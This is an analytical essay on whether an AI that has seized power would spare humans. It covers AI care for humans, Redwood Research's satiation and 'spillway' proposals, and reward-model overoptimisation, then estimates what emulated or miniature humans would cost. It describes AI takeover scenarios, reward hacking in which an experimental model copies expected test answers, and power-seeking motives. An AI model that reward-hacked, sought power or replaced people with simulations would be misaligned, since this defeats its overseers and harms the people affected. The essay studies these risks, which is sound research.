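Another participant accepted that an AI might care a little about humans but listed other ways that its care could fail to save them. The AI might care just as much about a nearly endless number of other things. With a trillion equal concerns, it could give each at most a trillionth of its resources, which under the invented figures would be enough to run a simulation but not to keep real people. Or it might go through its resources block by block, choosing the best use for each, and never find that keeping humans was the best use. This participant thought it strange to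 be confident in the fixed-share picture without more argument, and put the chance that niceness alone would save people at no more than about 25%.

Greenblatt gave a similar figure, about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to devote more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keeping humans alive, though elsewhere in the thread he put the chance of sufficient kindness at roughly 50%. The 85% in his original notes is higher because it includes compensation from outsiders.

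If an AI devotes resources to its weak preferences, that includes ones people would not welcome. The commenter who mentioned peaches asked why an AI acting on small motivations would preserve the Earth rather than make it beautiful, maximise law-abiding behaviour on it, or fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt said he had allowed for this. His notes give about an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want something that involves killing or drastically altering them, and a 4% chance that this causes extinction.

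### A bargain among sub-agents

The peaches commenter did think that relative caring made sense for one sort of mind, a "parliament" of sub-agents. Each sub-agent has one aim and some bargaining strength, and the AI does whatever they agree on instead of weighing everything on a single scale.

A standard solution to bargaining problems, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the members' gains, each raised to the power of that member's strength. Suppose one member wants only humans and has strength a, another wants everything else and has strength 1 − a, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They maximise

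h^a · (R − h)^(1 − a)

and the answer is again h = a·R. Each member's own preference is linear here, so neither of them has diminishing returns. The constant share comes from the bargain. This gives Greenblatt what he needs without the assumption that the commenter accused him of hiding.

It also changes what the AI chooses. In the cheapest-satisfier argument, the AI uses as few resources as possible on humans because it has other uses for them. The member that wants humans has no other uses for its resources, so it has little reason to choose the cheapest option, much like a department that loses whatever budget it hasn't spent by the end of the year.

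Say its budget is two billionths of the AI's resources, and real people still require a billionth and a simulated population a trillionth. If this member wants one human population that is as good as possible, and it values a simulation even slightly less than real people, it keeps the real people and uses the other billionth to improve their lives. If it wants as many human populations as it can get, it can have two real ones or two thousand simulated ones, and it picks the simulations unless it discounts them by more than 99.9%. If it has a threshold that a single simulation meets, it may run that simulation and let the other members have the rest. If its budget is only half a billionth, it can't keep real people, whatever it thinks of them.

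Greenblatt observed that people and organisations almost never do a good job of fulfilling tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that need very few resources, because getting round to them takes effort. A committee would help with this problem too, because a member with no other business would get round to the tiny priority.

One commenter on the notes gave a superintelligence about a 50% chance of becoming, in effect, a maximiser of its strongest motivation. The commenter accepted that today's language models seem to have a range of motivations, including kindness, but suspected that an AI able to reason about its own goals would come under pressure to make them stable, which might favour one motivation winning outright over several sharing power. A fixed division of power among motivations could also be stable, as a constitution is. The peaches commenter thought the idea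 of motivations sharing power was a poor description of generic agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions.

### Giving AIs preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Some researchers want AIs to have satiable preferences, because people could then satisfy them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) notes that training leaves AIs with wants that nobody intended, such as a wish for high scores. The post compares these wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person even though it isn't a moral motive. Still, most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. A developer who gives an AI the score it wants removes a reason for it to cheat or rebel.

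The post proposes a test for how large a payment is enough. The developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, and adjusts the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. If the AI values the neutral outcome at 0 and that cheap thing at 1, it values the payment at 0.99, which leaves it very little to gain by misbehaving.

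An informal trial on Claude Opus 4.6 produced almost no evidence either way. In two samples, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a guaranteed charity donation over a gamble in one and rejected both in the other. According to the post, the wording in one published transcript made the donation at least as good as the gamble, so choosing it showed nothing about satiation.

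Redwood Research doesn't offer this as a way to control a superintelligence. An AI far more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking over, and satisfying some of its wants can leave the others to determine its behavior. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, then once the 90% is satisfied, the desire for power drives nearly everything it does. Likewise, after a takeover, a satiable preference about humans would stop influencing what the AI did with the Earth once a simulation had satisfied it.

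A companion proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, goes further and would create such a preference deliberately. It is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Flawed training often rewards an AI for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method without doing the task. Developers would first teach the AI to want a high score on the current task, so that training strengthens this fairly harmless want instead of something worse. In deployment, the developer tells the AI that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. This works only if the AI believes the developer and has some better motives left to act on. Redwood Research warns that the method won't stop cheating that has become a reflex, because an unmet want isn't what causes it.

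*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports a first experiment, on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The team trained the model on synthetic documents about a persona called PRISM-4, which wants high scores in just this way, then on worked examples of the persona's reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. They put an error in one of the tests for each problem so that a correct program would fail, and showed the model all the tests so that it could cheat by copying in the expected answers. The prompt described the model as unsatiated during reinforcement learning, and as satiated on ten other problems.

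The team reports that this approach can reduce cheating at test time even after training has rewarded it. When the team left out the worked examples, the model cheated as much on the test problems as in training. Commenters asked whether satiation explained the reduction, since the model might have learned to cheat under one prompt and not carried the habit over to a different one. One suggested changing only a few words between the two prompts, so that little besides the claim about satiation would differ. Without a comparison like that, the result is weak evidence that the promised score satisfied something the model wanted.

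## What a learned concept of "human" selects under optimisation

An AI could devote a lot of resources to humans and still do nothing for the people now alive, if something else fits its concept of a human better than they do. Today's systems learn that concept from examples rather than from a definition supplied by developers, and the examples cover a tiny part of what a superintelligence could build. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can take a concept that an existing network has learned and search for whatever scores highest on it.

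### Fooling images

Take a network that classifies photographs. It gives each picture x a score s(x) for "lion", and training adjusts millions of internal numbers until photographs of lions get high scores. To find a picture with the highest possible score, an experimenter leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the picture. Calculus supplies the gradient, ∇s(x), which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The experimenter moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps,

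x_new = x + η·∇s(x)

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. The starting picture can be random noise.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that would get high confidence from two networks, one that read handwritten digits and one trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers hoped the pictures would be recognisable. They mostly used evolution instead of the gradient, mutating pictures at random and keeping those that got the highest confidence. Within 50 generations, the digit network was at least 99.99% confident that pictures that looked like static were digits.

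The photograph network was harder to fool at first. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, its median confidence was only 22%, although pictures in 45 classes had reached 99%. But with pictures built from smooth shapes and repeating patterns, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Following the gradient also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

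The pictures shared some features with the objects named in their labels. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search only had to produce features that distinguished a class from the others, not the rest of the object. Many of the pictures repeated the same feature. When the team deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it.

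Their main explanation is that a classifier estimates p(label | x), the probability of a label given a picture, but not p(x), the probability of coming across such a picture. The set of possible pictures it labels "lion" can be far larger than the set of lion photographs, and a search can end up anywhere in that larger set. A network that also modelled p(x) might be harder to fool, because it could discount a confident label on a picture unlike its training pictures.

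The team tried to correct the network's mistakes by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and evolution kept producing new fooling images. For photographs, the median confidence for newly evolved pictures fell from 88% to 12%. Part of that drop came from the network learning to recognise the drawing technique. When shown 70 pictures that people had bred with the same technique, it put 45 of them in the new class. The team also averaged the scores of three different networks, and still found pictures with at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 classes.

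### Recognisable pictures

Other researchers wanted to use the same search to find out what a network had learned, so they needed to reduce the static. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the usual methods. One penalises fine-grained noise. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that persist through these changes can build up. A third uses a second network, trained on real pictures, to keep the search close to them. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which came from the second network.

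Even with these fixes, some of what the networks had learned was odd. One unit that seemed to respond to dogs' heads actually responded mostly to fur texture, and also to a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

Changing a classifier's training improves the optimised images more than changing the search does. In adversarial training, a program alters each training picture to mislead the network, which must learn to classify the altered version correctly. The result is called a robust classifier. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), plain gradient ascent on the class scores of such a network produced images that resemble the class in question. The same procedure on an ordinary classifier makes changes that are imperceptible and meaningless to people, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with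 Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). So hard optimisation can produce a fairly good image of a class, such as dogs, when the network has learned a better concept of it.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) found that ordinary networks can also produce recognisable pictures if the search is right. Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Searching pixel by pixel produced the familiar noise. They then built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single coloured square up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once while shifting the picture and adding noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and a wintry Cambridge in 100 steps, without further training. The recognisable pictures and the noise both score highly on the same concept, and the constraint on the search determines which one it finds.

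Fort and Whitaker's method needed a further correction because the search tended to write the caption into the picture. CLIP gives a high score to an image containing the word "volcano", so a written label can serve as a very simple substitute for a volcano. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the score for "Optical Character Recognition".

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google that also accepts images. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read a word such as "Jupiter", then adjusted a grey square for 600 steps until the image produced similar activity. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed, with a hint about the category. In images made using the model's first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the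 seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrities. The hints raised these figures, since a random guess at a season is right a quarter of the time, and without hints only the animals were reliably recognisable. Failures are also weak evidence, because the search may have missed a recognisable image. Still, for many animals, the model's internal activity on reading the name held enough information about the animal's appearance for the search to recover a likeness, even though the model had never been explicitly trained to match words with pictures.

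### Over-optimising a reward model

Unlike pictures, work on reward models gives a measure of how far a search can go before the results get worse. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how the quality of the answers changes as a chatbot is pushed harder towards a high score.

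Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

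They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself changes so as to earn higher proxy scores. The team measured how far either method had moved the chatbot from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = average of log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

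taken over the answers the optimised chatbot gives. For best-of-n this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. They then defined d as the square root of KL, and found that the gold reward R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how badly the proxy misleads once the search has gone further. The team chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then checked it on results up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

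For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. The table shows this for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Ten tries give most of the benefit. The decline after the peak is slow, but at 24 million tries the chosen answer is no better than the chatbot's first answer would have been, even though its proxy score is higher than ever. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, and the gains are gone by d = 7.4. Distances under the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement.

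Results for individual questions are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored nearly four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored below zero. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

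Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a proxy reward. The first is random noise added to the true reward. If the noise and the true reward follow bell curves with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real however hard one searches, so the true reward never falls. It falls only with the second kind, where the proxy is wrong outside the range of its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They think errors of this second kind explain most of β. An AI whose concept of "human" was merely noisy would get beings somewhat less human than it expected. If the concept instead failed on things unlike its training examples, searching harder would make the result worse. A superintelligence would be exposed to this second problem because it would be choosing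 among things that have never existed.

Some newer training methods adjust the chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimisation still occurs with these methods, and that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits them when GPT-4 judges quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of training data matters, which the original curves had left unclear. Let K be the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows like

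√min(log M, K)

So optimising harder helps until K is about log M, after which the data contains nothing more to exploit. The test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, though a plain logarithm of M did almost as well. Either way, more data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

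The proof also offers some hope. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true reward, given all the evidence. However hard the search, optimising that proxy yields, on average, exactly the true reward it predicts. Over-optimisation happens when a proxy gives high scores that the evidence doesn't support. An AI that treated its concept of "human" as fallible evidence about who really counts could allow for gaps in that evidence and stay close to familiar cases. But if an AI simply wanted whatever its concept scored highly, there would be no separate true reward for its choices to fall short of.

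### The superstimulus human

A superstimulus is an artificial thing that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural thing does. Some birds, for example, will leave their own eggs to sit on a larger painted one. In reply to Christiano's argument about kindness, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he expects an AI that cared about something human-like to care about a superstimulus human, which by the AI's standard would be a much better object of kindness than anyone now alive. As a very speculative example, he suggested that for a language model this might be a mind far better suited to producing internet text than any person is. He thought few such beings would count as human by his standard, though they might by the AI's.

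If he is right, the reply that keeping real people takes few resources is much weaker. A superstimulus human would satisfy the AI's preference better than real people do, which amounts to a discount below 0. The AI would then make the swap even if it saved no resources, as with Soares's puppets.

However, a weak preference limits how much more the AI would use to get the superstimulus. Suppose it gives humans a weight of one millionth and rates the superstimulus 5% above real people. It would use up to 50 billionths more of its resources to have the superstimulus instead. If real people take one billionth, the superstimulus can take at most 51 times as much. Idealised humans might well be bigger and more elaborate than real ones, so this limit could rule some of them out.

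Another participant in the thread objected to the idea that a mind would look for whatever triggers its own kindness most strongly. A nice person is "nicely being nice", the participant wrote, rather than trying to be maximally nice. On this view, a motive to respect weaker agents influences the AI's plans and how its values develop, without making the AI search for plans that maximise some internal kindness score. The participant agreed, however, that strong optimisation over an AI's concepts might be a worry later in its development.

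The objection fits the experiments. Nguyen's team searched for images that scored highly, and the classifiers only did the scoring. People likewise use most of their concepts to recognise things, not to search for whatever fits them best. A father can recognise his daughter, and perhaps some doctored photograph would trigger that recognition more strongly than she does, but he has no wish to replace her with it. Whether a superintelligence would be like the father or like the search depends on how it makes decisions, and that can't be determined from evidence about image classifiers.

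Another reply in the thread was that an AI with some kindness would refuse to let its values develop in a direction it found horrifying. That would protect people from later changes to an AI that started out caring about them. It would not protect them if the AI's concept of "human" already fit the superstimulus better than it fit real people, because the AI would not find it horrifying to replace them.

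### Better concepts and harder searches

More capable models may also have better concepts, in which case a superstimulus human would look more like a person. There is some evidence for this. Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks steadily as the proxy gets larger. In the invented example, halving β doubles the peak reward and moves the peak from 147 samples to 24 million, so a moderately better concept can withstand a far longer search. In the 2024 work on direct methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adversarial training also produced recognisable dogs where ordinary training had produced static.

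But a superintelligence would also search much harder than anyone sampling from a chatbot, and these results don't show whether its concepts would improve fast enough to keep up. The trend in β was roughly logarithmic, so each further reduction of the same amount required multiplying the proxy's size. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

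Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, argues more generally in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI motives may form around human-like concepts. Today's systems learn from human writing first, so they learn what people mean by "honesty" or "harm" before anyone trains them to behave. He also points out that image classifiers are useful even though some images fool them, since a classifier of cat pictures only has to label enough of the images it is actually given correctly.

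That answer works well for a system whose inputs come from the ordinary world, but less well for an AI that can manufacture its own cases. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI has slightly wrong long-term goals and optimises them extremely hard, the world it creates will be roughly worthless by human standards. He places his hope in AIs that reject certain actions, such as seizing power, and don't optimise the future in this way at all. An AI that has already taken over did not reject seizing power, but it might still refuse to kill people while pursuing some other goal without restraint. That refusal has no internal score that a superstimulus could raise.

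One commenter was less troubled by the superstimulus and expected optimised humans still to be people in the ways that matter. That might be true, particularly if the AI learned its concept from human writing, where people care much more about one another's thoughts and feelings than about the shape of their faces. This would make the future less bleak, but the optimised humans would be different people from those who exist now.

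### The highest score and the lowest cost

All of these experiments searched for high scores. The cheapest-satisfier argument is about an AI that searches for the option needing the fewest resources among those that score well enough, and the two searches can lead to quite different results.

Suppose an AI scores options by how well they fit its concept of "human". A living person scores 0.95 and requires 1,000 units of resources, a superstimulus human scores 1.00 and requires 5,000, and a crude simulation scores 0.90 and requires 1. An AI that seeks the highest score builds the superstimulus. An AI that seeks the option requiring the fewest resources among those scoring at least 0.90 runs the simulation, but if its threshold is 0.93, it keeps the living person. An AI with a threshold has no reason to seek the highest possible score, so it is less exposed to the usual kind of over-optimisation,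 but something that requires very few resources might still score just above the threshold and replace the living person.

The "nicely nice" objection is weaker against the cheapest-satisfier argument than against Habryka's, because an AI that doesn't try to maximise its kindness can still accept a simulation in place of real people if it seems good enough.

Fooling images show that a concept can give high scores to things that lack most of what people care about in the original. They don't show that those things take fewer resources to make, since a fooling image of a lion has as many pixels as a photograph of one. The patterned pictures come closest to testing this, because the search started from simple patterns, added complexity gradually, and found high-scoring pictures that could be generated from fairly short instructions. The captions that kept appearing in CLIP's pictures also hint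 that a substitute can take fewer resources. But both teams searched only for high scores and didn't try to minimise the resources needed.

A more direct experiment would fix the score at, say, 99%, search for the smallest or simplest thing that reaches it, and ask people whether they recognise the result. Repeating it on larger models would show whether the result becomes more like the real thing as the concept improves. A test for "human" would have to go well beyond pictures and include whatever evidence a superintelligence would use to tell a person from an imitation, such as years of conversation or a scan of a working brain. An imitation that passed such a test might no longer take fewer resources than a real person.

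## What a simulated, miniature or simplified human would cost

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on just under 100 watts, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. The brain uses roughly 20 of those watts, though it is only about 2% of the body's weight. A substitute would save energy only if it used less power than this, and with present technology several of the obvious candidates wouldn't.

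### How much computation a brain takes

A FLOP is one arithmetical operation on a pair of numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a computer performs each second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first models the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. The second scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. The third uses the brain's energy supply to estimate the most it could compute. The fourth, which he only sketches, is based on how much information the brain's parts send one another. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough. He gave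 less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had published much larger numbers in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, ranging from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second. They multiplied the number of things the computer tracks by the operations each one takes per update and by the updates per second. The coarsest model they gave a figure for tracks 10^13 connections between groups of neurons, with one operation each and 100 updates a second, which makes 10^15. The finest tracks 10^25 separate molecules, with 1,000 operations each and 10^15 updates a second, which makes 10^43. In between are a network of individual spiking neurons (10^18), a model of the electrical currents in every branch of every neuron (10^22), and one that adds the cell's metabolites (10^25).

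The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, possibly by a quite different method. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to copy how a particular brain works, and nobody knows how detailed the copy must be. Participants at their workshop tended to expect that simulating spiking neurons would be enough, perhaps with some chemistry. So an AI that wanted clever, talkative beings could use Carlsmith's numbers, while one that wanted faithful copies of people would need Sandberg and Bostrom's.

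A less detailed model can be a better copy. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich in which the classic biophysical model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond and shows 19 of the features he was looking for, while his own much simpler equations take 13 and show 21. An AI that studied neurons for long enough might find other shortcuts like this.

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group post, reports that Bostrom equated 10^58 emulated lives with 10^85 operations in his book *Superintelligence*. That is 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second over a century, slightly above the range Carlsmith found plausible.

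### From computation to watts

A leading AI chip in 2026 performs about 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, more at lower precision and fewer at higher precision. A watt is a joule per second, so 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 watts, as much as ten human bodies or fifty brains use. Carlsmith's lowest figure would take 10 watts, and his highest plausible one would take 100 kilowatts.

These sums assume that the chip never has to wait for data. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power. According to the report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons converts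 this to 20,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, and expects them to spend most of their time moving data. At about a kilowatt each, they would use 20 megawatts, as much power as 200,000 human bodies use. Their servers would weigh roughly 300 tonnes, as much as several thousand people.

The comparison slightly favors the body, because it leaves out the energy lost in growing food. Crops turn around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A person fed by farming therefore uses around 10 kilowatts of sunlight, while a 1-kilowatt emulation uses 5 kilowatts. An AI that made food in factories could narrow this gap.

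Chips will improve, and physics sets a limit on how far the ordinary kind can go. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), notes from an interview Carlsmith did for his report. The principle is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Once erased, the bit is certainly 0 and has no entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means absorbing heat of at least

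E = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One FLOP erases many bits inside the chip. If it erases 1,000, a round guess, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−18 joules per FLOP, about 1/350,000 of what a chip uses now.

| What the computer reproduces | FLOP/s | Power on 2026 chips | Power at the Landauer limit |
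|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance, low estimate | 10^13 | 10 W | 0.03 mW |
| Task performance, middle estimate | 10^15 | 1 kW | 3 mW |
| Task performance, high estimate | 10^17 | 100 kW | 0.3 W |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1 MW | 3 W |
| Currents within neurons | 10^22 | 10 GW | 30 kW |
| Metabolites as well | 10^25 | 10 TW | 30 MW |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 W | 3 × 10^25 W |

On 2026 chips, a simulation takes less power than a body only if it needs fewer than 10^14 FLOP/s. At the Landauer limit, the break-even point rises to about 3 × 10^19, or at most a thousand times that if each operation erases a single bit. The simulations in the table's upper rows would then take very little power, but simulating individual molecules would still take about a thirteenth of the Sun's output. A living brain has all that molecular detail and runs on 20 watts, because nothing has to calculate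 what its molecules will do next. If an AI's standard for a human required that level of detail, the option that met it with the least power might well be made of flesh.

Carlsmith's energy method supports the upper rows for task performance. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, so the brain probably doesn't do the equivalent of many more operations than that. He doesn't consider the method conclusive, though he finds some arguments of this kind persuasive. The method also doesn't show how much computation it takes to copy a brain by brute force.

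Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer might avoid most erasing. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, three inputs could have produced it, so information is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to recover the input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine could do any calculation this way, copy the answer, and then run backwards to clear its workspace. It would still lose energy to something like friction, and it would have to erase bits to correct errors. But the frictional losses per operation shrink as the machine slows down, so no fixed minimum applies to each step, though nobody has built a large computer of this kind.

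With reversible computing, the energy needed to run an emulation might matter less than the material needed to build the computer. *On Eating the Sun* makes this argument about advanced computing in general, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit for a one-kilogram computer. A computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. For a kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, so in principle even the molecular simulation would fit in a speck of matter. Nobody knows how to build a computer close to this limit, so it is better evidence that physics permits very small emulations than that an AI would ever run one.

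As with the invented figures earlier, going from a watt to a milliwatt per simulated person would matter mainly to an AI that wants as many humans as its budget allows. (A living body's 100 watts may in any case be a small part of what sparing people costs, if sparing them delays the AI's expansion.)

### A world to live in, and how fast to run it

An emulated brain needs a body and surroundings, or it has nothing to see or do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^14 FLOP/s for a body with all its muscles and several times that for surroundings that would convince all the senses. They called the surroundings a minuscule part of the total, which is true if the brain takes 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP/s. But if it takes 10^15, Carlsmith's figure, the body and surroundings increase the computation by more than half. If 10^13 is enough for the brain, the surroundings take dozens of times as much computation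 as the brain does.

The AI could save a lot of computation on the simulated world, which can be convincing without being accurate. Someone who isn't paying attention to an object may not notice when its length changes by 20%. The computer also needs full detail only for what falls on the centre of the retina. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation could function in the game engines and virtual worlds of their time, but that a person would probably find them confining. An AI that cared whether people existed but not whether they were comfortable would have little reason to build anything better.

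Slowing an emulation down reduces its power use in proportion. At a hundredth of normal speed, the 1-kilowatt emulation uses 10 watts, a tenth of what a body uses, but an 80-year life takes 8,000 years to run. On ordinary chips, the energy for the whole life stays about the same. Running slowly saves power for an AI that wants a certain number of people to exist at once, but saves little or no energy for one that wants a certain number of years of human experience. It doesn't save memory either, because a computer that ran a hundred people in turn on one set of processors would still have to store the ninety-nine who were waiting.

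A faster simulation can also suit an AI with a modest preference. At a thousand times normal speed, 80 simulated years pass in about a month. If the AI only wanted a human life to take place, it could then use the machine for something else.

### Copying a particular person

None of these figures include the resources needed to copy a person into the computer. To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each one under an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from section to section. This destroys the brain, so an AI that copied living people this way would kill them.

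Mapping human brains would also be slow and expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so the same microscopes would need about 12,000 years. Schons estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring map and tens of billions for each one after that, assuming computers take over nearly all the checking of traced neurons. At $20 billion each, mapping eight billion people would cost more than a million years of the world's current economic output.

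A superintelligence would presumably find a cheaper way to scan a brain, as human researchers already have. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The AI would also need to scan each person only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan takes 10^12 joules, as much energy as a person's body uses in about 320 years. An emulation that runs on one watt would save that much energy, compared with the body, in roughly the same time, which is very short for an AI with plans for the galaxy. An AI that would accept an invented person could skip the scan.

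Today nobody can emulate even a worm. Schons thinks an emulation must include the full wiring, certain cells other than neurons, systems such as hormones, and how the wiring changes with activity. No existing model has all of these. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A 2024 model built on the fly's wiring reproduced its grooming and its feeding response to sugar, with most of the virtual brain silenced. Even in the worm, the best recordings capture only about half of the neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

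The nearest thing to a human-scale model came from Fudan University in 2024. It had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken ten hours. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model doesn't contain the researcher's memories or anyone else's.

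Schons tentatively guesses that a first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades as a likely timescale. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains, and he treats copying an individual's personality and memories as a later, more speculative step. If an AI's technology developed in the same order, generic substitutes would become available first, and the AI might settle for them before it could emulate the particular people who hoped to survive that way.

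### Miniature bodies

An AI that insisted on flesh and blood could try making people smaller. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that animals' resting energy use follows a simple rule across a huge range of sizes. For a mass of M kilograms it is about

70 · M^0.75 kilocalories a day

For a 70-kilogram person, the rule gives about 1,690 kilocalories a day, or 82 watts. Activity and digestion account for the rest of the 100 watts. For a 7-kilogram person, it gives about 300 kilocalories a day, or 15 watts. Making the body ten times lighter therefore cuts its energy use by a factor of only 5.6, because small animals burn more energy per kilogram.

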